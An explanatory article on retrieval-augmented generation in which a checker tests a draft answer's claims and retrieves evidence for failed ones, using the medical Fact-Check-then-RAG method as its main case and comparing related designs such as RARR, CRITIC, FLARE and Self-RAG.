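# Retrieval triggered by unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation

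## The basic ideas of retrieval and claim checking

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives (the prompt). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. The search usually runs on the user's question or a rewording of it (question-driven retrieval). In a less common design, the model drafts an answer first (targeted retrieval). A checker, made up of a second model and a search system, then tests each statement in the draft, and the answering model receives documents chosen for the statements that failed. The clearest form of this design is Fact-Check-then-RAG, which Tran, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed for medical questions in *LEAF*.

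Both designs respond to the same weakness: a language model left to itself can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

### Why the errors read so well

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each reply is a valid date, so a reader can't detect the error from its form.

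Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the statistics of its training text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so the model can learn them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from other people's, and for each person 364 dates are wrong and only one is right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also argue that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors at this stage, while recurring regularities do not. A model can therefore write fluently and still state falsehoods.

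According to the 2025 paper, for facts without a pattern, the error rate after the first stage should be at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If one birthday in five appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no mistakes. The proof treats any model as a classifier that labels a sentence valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If this classifier often confuses valid sentences with invalid ones, the model must also write invalid ones, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.

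The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which the first stage of training encourages. It does not rule out a system that never invents answers, such as a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to all others. Later training could move a model partway towards this behaviour, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold and set the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

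Search supplies facts the model lacks, but it doesn't change this incentive. When the documents don't answer the question, a model scored this way still does better by guessing.

### Searching with the question

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split the articles in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million 100-word pieces, called passages. Systems work with passages because a whole article is long and mostly irrelevant to any one question.

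The retriever is the component that ranks passages against a query. In this system one neural network turned each passage z into a list of numbers, d(z), and another turned the question x into a list of the same length, q(x). The retriever then scored the pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Passages with higher sums rank higher. The system can compute the lists for all passages in advance and store them in an index, so that only the question needs processing when somebody asks it. Lewis and colleagues joined each of the top-ranked passages to the question, used the model to compute how likely each possible answer was given each passage, and combined the results. An operator can replace the document collection with a newer one without retraining the model.

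The last step is often simpler in later systems. MedRAG, a medical toolkit from *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), puts the retrieved passages before the question and prompts the model to reason step by step. Its largest document collection, MedCorp, combines Wikipedia, the research database PubMed, the clinical reference StatPearls and medical textbooks. Many pipelines also have a reranker, a model that reorders the retriever's candidates to put the most useful first, as *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025) describes.

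Retrieval depends on the query. Huang (2026) observes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a fixed query works when the question names the entity and the relation that the search has to find. Medical exam questions often describe a patient instead and leave the reader to infer the disease or the drug.

In an example from Tran and colleagues, a question describes a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer and asks by which action the drug that caused his symptoms is expected to help him. The question doesn't name the drug, so a search with its text may well return passages about bladder cancer, when the useful passage is one on how a particular chemotherapy drug works. The model's draft answer attributed the patient's hearing loss to cisplatin, but it chose the wrong action, stabilising microtubules (part of a cell's internal scaffolding) instead of cross-linking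 DNA. Although the draft was wrong, it contained the drug name that a good search needed. Queries built from its statements were about cisplatin's mechanism of action, and one of the passages they returned was about the cross-linking of DNA.

A draft can also get key terms wrong, such as the name of a drug. Huang points out that a complete draft gives a search more to work with than a single sentence does, but also contains more unsupported assumptions, and that one mistaken entity can lead later searches to a coherent answer about the wrong subject. The case for targeted retrieval therefore depends on how often a faulty draft has the right key terms but the wrong conclusion, which only experiments can determine.

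### Splitting an answer into claims and rating them

A checker needs to judge claims separately because one sentence can contain both true and false ones. For example, the invented sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and medicine" makes four claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and each of the two prizes. The last is false, since her second prize was in chemistry. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either miss the error or reject three correct claims.

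*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of factual accuracy based on this observation. It counts atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. In the biographies collected from ChatGPT for the paper, sentences contained an average of 4.4 atomic facts, and 40 per cent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. An answer's score is the fraction of its atomic facts that are supported, so the Curie sentence would get 0.75.

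Splitting an answer into separate statements is difficult because sentences depend on the ones around them. One draft answer in the LEAF paper, about a boy with hip pain, includes the statement that "this approach" is often used for his condition. That sentence alone doesn't identify the approach, a Pavlik harness (a brace that holds the hip still), or the condition, a slipped growth plate at the top of the thigh bone. Tran and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite such statements so that each makes sense by itself. They also check whole sentences, whereas Min and colleagues check single facts. Checking whole sentences takes fewer searches, but one wrong detail can make an otherwise correct sentence fail the check.

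To rate a claim, the checker turns it into search queries, collects passages, and gives the claim and passages to a language model, which assigns a label. The LEAF checker labels each statement Supported or Not Supported, and a single unsupported statement is enough to flag an answer, however long. It flagged the bladder-cancer draft because only one of its five statements was supported, a score of 0.2. The score gives every statement equal weight, so "The answer is C" counts as much as a passing remark about the patient's history. Min and colleagues state equal weight as an assumption of their own measure.

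A checker with only two labels also merges two kinds of unsupported claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) separates claims that the passages refute from ungrounded claims, which the passages do not back but which may be true. The difference seems important for any method that reuses the checker's documents. A refuted claim comes with a contradicting passage that the model can use to correct itself, but for an ungrounded claim, the search may have found nothing useful.

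### Supported, faithful and true

Papers on this subject use three standards that are easy to confuse. A claim is *true* if it matches the world. An answer is *faithful* to a document if it says only what that document states. A claim is *supported* if the evidence that the checker found backs it.

Huang distinguishes the first two with an example in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and someone asks who holds it today. A model that copies the name from the passage gives a faithful but wrong answer, while one that names the new holder from memory gives a correct answer that the passage doesn't support. If the question were who held the office according to the document, the first answer would be correct.

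Whether a claim is supported depends on what the search returns. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of a claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, so the claim is supported or refuted depending on which revision the retriever finds. A more common problem is missing evidence. In work by Min and colleagues, human annotators marked a statement that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the Romanian newspaper *Românul* as unsupported. This information is missing from Arbore's Wikipedia page but appears on the newspaper's page.

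An unsupported claim may therefore still be true. Min and colleagues deliberately test for support from a given source rather than for truth, because sources conflict and they think users should choose which one to trust. That choice matters a good deal in medicine, where a checker that uses an old textbook will mark outdated advice as supported.

### How often a checker is right

Two kinds of mistake are possible. A checker can pass a wrong answer, in which case no new search follows and the error stands. Or it can flag a correct one, a false alarm, and then the model has to reconsider an answer that needed no repair, with some risk of spoiling it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right:

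| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Checker flags it | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of passed answers that are correct, here 45 of 50, or 90 per cent. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker passes, here 45 of 70, or 64 per cent. The other 25 correct answers are false alarms, which make up half of the 50 answers the checker flagged. Tran and colleagues use these definitions. Other papers measure how well the checker finds errors, and by their definitions the same table gives a precision of 50 per cent (25 of the 50 flagged answers are wrong) and a recall of 83 per cent (25 of the 30 wrong answers are flagged). Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definitions.

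Authors often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 75 per cent for the checker in the table. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of automated fact-checking, caution that such measures can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. For example, a checker that passed all 100 of the invented model's answers would catch no errors, but it would have a precision of 70 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 82 per cent, which is higher than the F1 of the checker in the table.

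### The tests

Most of the direct evidence on targeted retrieval comes from five sets of medical questions, which Xiong and colleagues combined into a benchmark called MIRAGE. The benchmark has 7,663 questions, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a paper on medical leaderboards.

- **MedQA** has multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, many of them patient vignettes.
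- **MMLU-Medical** is the medical part of a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- **MedMCQA** draws its multiple-choice questions from Indian medical examinations.
- **PubMedQA** asks yes/no questions derived from biomedical research articles. The MIRAGE version withholds the accompanying text, so the system has to find its own evidence.
- **BioASQ** here means the yes/no questions from a long-running challenge on biomedical literature.

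All five score only the option chosen. A model therefore gets full credit for a right answer reached through false reasoning, and none if a single late error in otherwise sound reasoning leads it to the wrong option.

**FActScore** is the name of both a measure and a test. For the test, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked each model to "Tell me a bio of" each one, and checked the resulting claims against Wikipedia. They describe the score as factual precision, meaning the share of an answer's claims that are supported, not the precision of a checker. The score does not penalise omissions, so a model that writes three safe sentences about a person, or declines to answer about obscure people, can outscore one that attempts a full biography.

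## How retrieval after a failed check works, step by step

In Fact-Check-then-RAG, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct writes the answers, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, checks them. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long outperformed them. The checker, which Tran and colleagues call RAFE (Retrieval-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches the MedCorp collection with the ColBERT retriever. The method changes only the prompts, so it should also work with a proprietary model that an operator can't retrain.

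### The procedure

For one multiple-choice question, the steps are:

```
draft = answer(question, options)
statements = split_and_make_self_contained(draft)

for each statement s:
    docs[s] = none
    repeat 3 times:
        query = write_query(question, s, docs[s])
        docs[s] = docs[s] + search(query)
    label[s] = rate(question, s, docs[s])

score = number labelled Supported / number of statements

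if score = 1:
    return draft
else:
    failed_docs = docs of all statements labelled Not Supported
    return answer(failed_docs, question, options)
```

The score near the end is the paper's factuality score. An answer passes only if it scores 1. The draft answer to the bladder-cancer question scored 0.2, so the model had to answer the question again.

The pseudocode shows the version that Tran and colleagues tested. In the method they describe, the checker also examines each regenerated answer, and the cycle repeats until an answer passes. They ran only one round in their experiments, citing limited time and resources, so their accuracy figures count the first regenerated answer whether or not it would have passed a second check.

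### How the checker searches

The checker writes each query from the question, the statement and the passages it has found so far. Its instructions call for one query that could find new evidence for or against the statement. A second query can therefore follow up a drug name or a diagnosis from the first set of results. The instructions also specify a "Google Search query", although the search runs on MedCorp. This wording probably comes from SAFE, an earlier checker that used Google. Tran and colleagues state in their 2024 preprint that they adapted SAFE.

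In the paper's worked example, each query returns three passages, so the three queries for a statement can return up to nine. A draft of five statements would need 15 searches, which can return up to 45 passages.

The checker runs these steps on every statement, true or false, because the search has to happen before a statement can pass or fail. Only the last step is "targeted", since the new prompt includes the passages for failed statements and leaves out the rest. The method therefore searches far more than question-driven retrieval does, and it saves only prompt space. That saving can be small, because if four of five statements fail, up to 36 passages qualify for the new prompt, and the paper gives no rule for trimming them. In the worked examples, the system reuses the passages that the checker has already found, though one sentence in the method section could mean that it runs a new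 search for the failed statements.

ColBERT ranks passages differently from the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, which turned a whole passage into one list of numbers. ColBERT keeps a separate list for each token (a word or part of a word). For each token in the query it finds the most similar token in the passage, and it adds up these best matches:

score(query, passage) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ( qᵢ · dⱼ )

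Here qᵢ is the list for the i-th token of the query, and dⱼ is the list for the j-th token of the passage. Any word in the query, even one included by mistake, can therefore raise the rank of passages that contain something similar.

### How the checker rates a statement

The rating prompt sets a looser standard than the name "fact-check" suggests. The checker judges whether the statement is supported by the "context", meaning the exam question with its answer options, and may consult the passages "if necessary". A statement also counts as supported if it is "a proper action or reasoning" in the circumstances.

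No textbook describes the 13-year-old boy in the hip-pain question, so no passage could directly support a statement about the best management for him. The checker has to use the details of the case and general medical knowledge, but it can then reach a verdict based mainly on what Qwen2 learned in training.

In the hip-pain case, for example, one draft suspected an infected joint and recommended surgical drainage. According to the fuller transcript in the preprint by Tran and colleagues, the checker's first objection was that the case mentions no signs of inflammation or infection. It then considered the passages, which covered other causes of hip pain in children, and concluded that none of those conditions would call for drainage without further evidence, so the verdict was Not Supported. The first objection was based on the question, and a checker without any documents could have made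 it.

A failed rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the passages contain a correction. This matters because the next step receives the passages but not the checker's reasoning.

### What the new prompt contains

The regeneration prompt published by Tran and colleagues contains the passages, the question, the options and a short instruction to choose an answer and explain it, using the passages if necessary. It leaves out the draft, the failed statements, the verdicts and the checker's reasons, so nothing in it indicates that the model has already answered or that one of the options has just failed a check.

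The prompt therefore has the same form as in ordinary question-driven retrieval, and the check influences the new answer only through the choice of passages. Fact-Check-then-RAG also differs in adding documents only after a draft has failed, whereas question-driven retrieval adds them for every question. If documents sometimes distract a model from an answer it already had right, Fact-Check-then-RAG gains accuracy by leaving passing drafts unchanged, even if its passages are no better. A comparison of final accuracy can't separate this gain from any gain due to better passages.

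The passages may not differ much either. For the failed statement about surgical drainage, the checker's query was "13-year-old boy knee hip groin pain unable to bear weight best management", a shortened version of the question that doesn't mention the mistaken diagnosis. It found a passage on the correct diagnosis, a slipped growth plate. The passage lists obesity as a risk factor, and the boy is obese. A question-driven system that rewords the question before searching might well have sent the same query.

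The paper then shows the model choosing the right treatment, surgical pinning, with these passages in its prompt. This is weak evidence that the passages led the model to this choice, because the printed answer matches, word for word, one of the five answers the paper lists as original drafts for the same question. The model was sampling with a setting that makes its wording vary a lot, so two independent answers are very unlikely to be identical. Either the list or the example seems to contain the wrong text.

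### The bladder-cancer question

The paper's main example is the bladder-cancer question, where the draft had the right drug, cisplatin, but the wrong mechanism, "hyperstabilization of microtubules". Drugs that work this way make part of the cell's scaffolding too rigid for the cell to divide. Cisplatin instead forms links within and between DNA strands, which stop the cell from copying its DNA.

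Tran and colleagues show the three searches for the failed final statement:

| Query | What the top passage is about |
|---|---|
| Which drugs for this bladder cancer cause this type of hearing loss? | Causes of high-frequency hearing loss |
| Cisplatin side effects | How cisplatin and a related drug build up in kidney cells |
| Which chemotherapy agent for bladder cancer causes hearing loss due to hyperstabilization of microtubules? | A textbook table of common chemotherapy drugs |

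The second query names the drug, which the first does not. The checker then rated the statement Not Supported, on the grounds that cisplatin is a common treatment for bladder cancer and that microtubules were not the most plausible choice given how the drugs in question work. The new prompt contained the three passages, the question and the options. The model answered "cross-linking of DNA", which the checker rated Supported.

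The paper shows only the opening words of each passage, and those words don't describe how cisplatin works. The table of drugs may describe it further on. Alternatively, the passages may only have directed the model to cisplatin, with the mechanism coming from its training. In that case, the method would help less with facts the model never learned.

A separate diagram of the same case shows one query for each of the five statements. The query for the third statement, on how cisplatin works, returned a passage about the cross-linking of DNA. That passage is the most useful in the example, but it isn't among the three in the new prompt, which shows only the results for the final statement. If the third statement was the one that passed, the selection rule would discard its passages, even though the query for a correct statement can retrieve the evidence needed to correct a later one.

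### Searching with a false claim

The third query in the table assumes that some drug for bladder cancer damages hearing by stabilising microtubules, but none does. This mistake comes from the draft, and the retriever, ColBERT, cannot reject it. It returns the passages whose words best match the query.

This can help because a passage about microtubule stabilisation will usually name the drugs that work this way, and if cisplatin isn't among them, a careful reader can infer that the claim is wrong. In the diagram, the query "cisplatin mechanism of action microtubule stabilization cancer treatment" returned a passage about docetaxel, a different cancer drug that does stabilise microtubules. A checker given both the claim and the passage can detect the mismatch.

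The answering model receives the passage without the claim or the verdict, which puts it in a worse position. The passage is about a cancer drug whose mechanism is one of the five options. A model that had not firmly identified the drug as cisplatin could take the passage as support for the wrong answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with search engines, where results match a user's biased query and so seem to confirm it.

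Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, measured how much a slanted search text changes the documents a fact-checking system finds and the verdicts it gives. In the system they used, Llama 3.1 first writes an imaginary article about a claim, and the search then looks for real documents that resemble it. For 500 claims, they told the model to write articles that supported the claim, opposed it, or were balanced. Only 42 per cent of the documents found with either the supporting or the opposing articles were found with both, but the verdicts barely changed. Supporting articles raised the share of claims rated "supported" by 4 percentage points, and opposing articles changed no label's share by more than 0.8 points.

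These shifts are net figures, so individual verdicts may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The slant was also weaker than intended, since the model refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims. Still, the result suggests that a checker can cope with a one-sided search. The result is less reassuring for Fact-Check-then-RAG as a whole, because it passes the documents themselves to another model.

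Other experiments test whether false search text retrieves worse documents. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) had seven models write passages to add to search queries, then separated the passages that contained a sentence supported by the known evidence from those that didn't. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia facts, searching with the claim alone found 31 per cent of the relevant evidence in the top five results. With passages written by GPT-4o-mini added, the figure was 40.5 per cent when the passage contained a supported sentence and 23.8 per cent when it didn't. But the 31 per cent is an average over all claims, and those for which the model wrote no supported sentence may be obscure ones whose evidence is hard to find with any search. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that the added text did harm.

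The effect of adding words to a query also depends on the retriever. Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, counted the words added to each query that no relevant document supported, and found about 28 per query for one common method and 57 for another. On one set of web searches, the first method raised the ranking score of a simple keyword retriever from 0.51 to 0.63 but lowered that of a stronger, trained retriever from 0.73 to 0.58. Filtering out most of the unsupported words made little difference to ranking quality on average. Wrong words are therefore often harmless, and the greater danger may be giving a good retriever a long, noisy query when a short one would have been enough.

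All these methods add whole passages to the query, whereas RAFE writes a single line, and only one of its three cisplatin queries contained the false mechanism. I expect this to make the search less noisy, but one wrong phrase can be enough to retrieve a misleading document, as the docetaxel passage shows. A simple precaution would be to ask how the drug works without naming the claimed mechanism.

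### How strict the pass rule should be

Requiring a score of 1 makes it hard for long answers to pass. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct statements, and its mistakes are independent. A correct answer of ten statements then passes about 60 per cent of the time, and a correct answer of twenty passes about 36 per cent of the time. In practice, RAFE flagged 230 of Llama's 936 correct answers on MedQA.

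RAFE has only two labels, so a harmless aside with no evidence behind it can fail an answer. Some checkers reduce this problem by setting aside statements that don't need checking. The version of SAFE in *Confirmation bias* (2025) filters out statements that a web search couldn't verify before checking the rest, and it has a label for irrelevant ones.

The other obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026), a system that writes long documents from confidential files, accepts a section once the checker finds support for 80 per cent of its claims. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent improved the faithfulness measures slightly but led to more rounds of revision. At that threshold, the checker rejected valid claims in legal texts because their specialist wording didn't appear in the passages, and the needless revisions sometimes made the prose worse.

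A rule that suits a long report may not suit an exam question. A five-statement answer with four true statements and a wrong conclusion scores 0.8 and would pass under Singh's rule. In the hip-pain case, the four wrong answers scored 0.5, 0.64, 0.73 and 0.75, while the right one scored 1. Two of the wrong answers would have passed at a threshold of 0.7. This is only one question, but it shows that a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. A rule that gave more weight to the conclusion, or required it to pass along with most of the reasoning, seems better than either a strict or a loose count.

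### Whether to show the model its failed claim

Singh gives the revising model the old section, a list of the failed claims and newly found evidence, and tells it to change only the sentences containing those claims. This method, claim rewriting, is hardly possible unless the model is given the failed claims. Regeneration can be done with or without them.

Including the failed claim in the prompt would make better use of the check. In the bladder-cancer case, the checker had already rated the microtubule option implausible, and one line in the prompt could have included that result. Without that line, the model may read the new passages and repeat its mistake. The docetaxel passage would also be less risky alongside a note that the draft had wrongly attributed the microtubule mechanism to cisplatin.

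False alarms, however, are a reason to leave the verdict out of the prompt. If the checker flags a correct answer, including the verdict pushes the model to abandon that answer, whereas without it the model can reach the same conclusion again. Leaving out the draft also keeps the model from building on its earlier reasoning, which may contain errors that the checker missed. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how often the checker is right. If it raises many false alarms, leaving this information out of the published prompt looks sensible, although Tran and colleagues don't present the omission as a deliberate choice.

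### When to stop

The loop in the paper runs until an answer passes, with no stated limit on the number of rounds, so for some questions it would never end. If MedCorp contains nothing about a true statement that the model keeps making, the answer fails the check every round. Singh stops after three rounds for this or a similar practical reason.

More rounds also give a faulty checker more chances to pass a wrong answer. Suppose the checker passes one wrong answer in five, and the model writes a new wrong answer each time. The chance that a wrong answer passes within three checks is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The system would then return that answer as verified. Capping the number of rounds limits this risk, but the system still needs a rule for what to return when it reaches the cap, such as the highest-scoring answer or the original draft.

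A system also needs a rule for when to stop searching within a single check. RAFE always searches three times. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared one search with several more elaborate procedures that let a model ask follow-up questions. The comparison used 293 claims, with a small open model as judge. In small collections where the evidence was easy to find, one search combining keywords with learned similarity returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The elaborate procedures made two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving accuracy.

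That result alone would be weak evidence about MedCorp, which is large. But they also ran the same claims against full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with one search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and none of the elaborate procedures recovered the loss. Searching in sequence is more likely to help with medical vignettes than with most of these claims, because the first search may have to identify the drug before the second can look up information about it. Even so, RAFE's three searches should be tested against one before anyone assumes that the extra two are worth running.

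### When no document settles the claim

RAFE's Not Supported label covers both refuted and ungrounded statements, so a correct answer can fail the check because it is ungrounded. Irrelevant passages can then enter the new prompt and distract the model from that answer.

A third label would separate the two. *CLAIMGATE* (2026), a system for checking spoken legal and clinical claims, uses "supported", "contradicted" and "not covered". It assigns "not covered" when it finds no relevant rule in its sources or when the model's output is unreadable, because its designers consider a wrong verdict worse than none. A regeneration system could use such a label to pass on only the contradicting passages, but this would depend on a checker that recognises contradictions. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) tested a checker with three similar labels on legal answers and found it clearly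 weak at recognising contradictions, though the test contained few contradictory claims.

The system also has to decide what to do with the unsettled claim. Singh's revision prompt tells the model to weaken or remove it. *CheckRLM* (2026), which corrects a model's reasoning with retrieved documents, leaves the text unchanged if the documents contain nothing relevant. Weakening or removing unsettled claims loses true statements that the collection doesn't cover, while leaving them unchanged keeps false ones. For a medical answer that a patient might act on, I find weakening or removing the claim easier to defend, provided the reader can see that something is missing. In a multiple-choice exam, neither policy helps much because the model must pick an option anyway, so keeping the draft's choice may be the better default.

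Before acting on a missing-evidence label, a system should also check whether the evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues found 34 claims in the small collections that the system had labelled "not enough information" after a single search, although the evidence settled them. For 33 of these claims, the judge already had the complete evidence. It had not decided either way in 15 cases, and in the other 18 it had reached a verdict that automatic consistency rules then overturned. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search had found the sentence that refutes it, and the judge's written reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the judge then entered "supported". The rules found no passage to back that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information". Another search could not have corrected this error, but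 rereading the same passages might have.

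## Other designs that search during or after writing

Fact-Check-then-RAG belongs to a family of designs that goes back to at least 2022. These designs differ in what triggers a search, what text serves as the query, and how the system uses the documents. Several papers on the other designs varied one of these choices and kept the rest of the system the same, which gives some idea of how much each choice matters.

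The systems from 2022 and 2023 ran on models such as PaLM, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Current models are far better, so the old scores are useful mainly for comparing variants within one experiment.

### Repairing a finished text

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that corrects text from any other model. In one example from its prompts, a text contains the claim that breathing switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. PaLM, a large Google language model, turns this into a question about how often the switch happens, and a web search finds an article that gives about two hours. PaLM then compares the answers implied by the text and the article. Because they differ, it changes the number and leaves the other sentences alone.

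The system writes questions about every part of the text, so like Fact-Check-then-RAG, it searches for evidence on both true and false claims. It then works through the retrieved passages one at a time. It rejects very large edits because these tended to make the text follow the passage instead of the original.

Gao and colleagues judged the edits on attribution and preservation. Attribution is the share of sentences that human annotators judged to be fully supported by the collected passages. Preservation is higher when the edit changes fewer characters, and it drops to zero if the edit alters the text's intent. If attribution were the only measure, an editor could get a perfect score by replacing the text with a copy of a web page.

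The RARR paper summarises the trade-off as up to 13 points more attribution for changes to 10 to 20 per cent of the text, although its human ratings show gains of 8, 7 and 15 points on the three test sets. On PaLM's answers to factual questions, attribution rose from 35 to 43 per cent, with a preservation score of 83. EFEC, an earlier editing model, reached 48 per cent but scored only 10 for preservation, partly because it often reduced a whole passage to one sentence. Even after RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences in each set lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence.

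The same paper compared three kinds of query on the factual questions. Searching with questions raised the score on an automatic version of the attribution measure by about 9 points, compared with 3 for searching with each sentence of the text and 2 for searching with the whole text. Searching with a sentence also tended to return passages that repeated its mistakes. A sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches led to an article that made the same claim, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article naming South Carolina. RAFE's query about microtubules had the same weakness as the peach sentence.

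Local edits can leave an argument inconsistent. One test question asked whether the cartoon character Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five. The text said he has five fingers on each hand and concluded that one hand was enough. The system corrected the number to four but did not change the conclusion. Regeneration avoids this problem because the model works out the conclusion again.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) repeats the check and writes a new answer each time. The model first answers with step-by-step reasoning. It then searches Google to test whether the answer is plausible and true, reads short extracts from the results, and writes a critique. The next prompt contains the question, the old answer and the critique, so it includes an account of what was wrong, which the Fact-Check-then-RAG prompt doesn't. The cycle runs up to three times and ends early if the answer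 stops changing.

On 500 questions from each of three general-knowledge tests, CRITIC raised ChatGPT's F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, by an average of 7.7 points. The average gain was only 2.3 points when the model made up its own evidence instead of searching, so most of the benefit came from the search. When Gou and colleagues used the reference answers to find the wrong answers and corrected only those, the gain rose to 12.4 points. The gain was nearly five points lower under the ordinary procedure because it made some right answers worse. A better checker could recover much of that difference without any change to the search.

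*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) has the model check its own draft without searching. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them from memory, and revises the draft where the answers conflict with it. This can work because a model may recall a fact correctly when asked for it directly, after getting it wrong in a long text. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, list FActScore results of 55.9 for biographies by the 65-billion-parameter Llama model and 71.4 with Chain-of-Verification. Some of that gain may come from dropping doubtful claims, which FActScore doesn't penalise.

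The method cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may therefore confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields that need current information.

### Searching while the model writes

In an answer of several paragraphs, later sentences can build on an early mistake. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method intended to catch such mistakes. After an initial search with the question, the model writes a provisional next sentence. The sentence stays if every token in it has a probability of at least θ, a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence with the new passages in its prompt.

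FLARE also uses the provisional sentence as the search query. That sentence may be wrong, and searching for "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either deletes the low-probability words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on questions that require two facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" The model's answer exactly matched the reference for 28 per cent of questions without any search, 39 per cent with one search on the question, and 51 per cent with FLARE. Deleting the doubtful words from the query added about two percentage points. Looking ahead mattered more, since a simpler version that searched before every sentence scored 49 per cent when the query was a draft of the next sentence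 and 39 per cent when it was the sentence already written.

On yes/no questions that need general knowledge, such as "Would a pear sink in water?", searching once, with the question as the query, lowered accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent. FLARE raised it to 77 per cent, but accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than about half of the sentences. It gave no significant gain on short dialogue replies, where one search may be enough, or on long explanatory answers to open-ended questions.

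FLARE's trigger measures the model's uncertainty, so a false statement generated with high confidence does not set off a search. The design relies on earlier findings that low probability often indicates missing knowledge, but it does not follow that high probability indicates knowledge.

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to decide when to search. Before each sentence, the model can produce a special marker that calls the retriever. It then writes one candidate sentence for each passage found. Further markers rate whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is on a scale of one to five. The system ranks the candidates with a score of this form:

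score = p(sentence) + w₁ · relevance + w₂ · support + w₃ · usefulness

The weights w let an operator favour well-supported sentences for factual work without retraining the model. A separate threshold controls how readily it searches.

To produce the training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of marker. They trained a second model on these labels, used it to insert markers into a larger body of text, and trained the final model on that text. Self-RAG therefore learned when to search from GPT-4's labels, and its training did not test whether searching led to a better answer.

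Kang and colleagues' EVER system checks each sentence before the model writes the next one. The model picks out details such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes/no question. It then uses search results to label each detail true, false or lacking enough information. The model corrects false details, but rewrites the whole sentence if a detail lacks evidence. If the evidence is still missing after the rewrite, the system marks the sentence "not sure" to warn the reader, which a checker with only two labels can't do.

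EVER reached a FActScore of 76.9 on biographies written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 37.8 for RARR and 36.8 for the unchecked drafts. Kang and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to early correction, but the comparison doesn't isolate timing. RARR edits only when a passage disagrees with the text, while EVER also rewrites claims that have no evidence. RARR was also designed around PaLM, a far larger model than the one in this test.

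### Grading the passages before the answer

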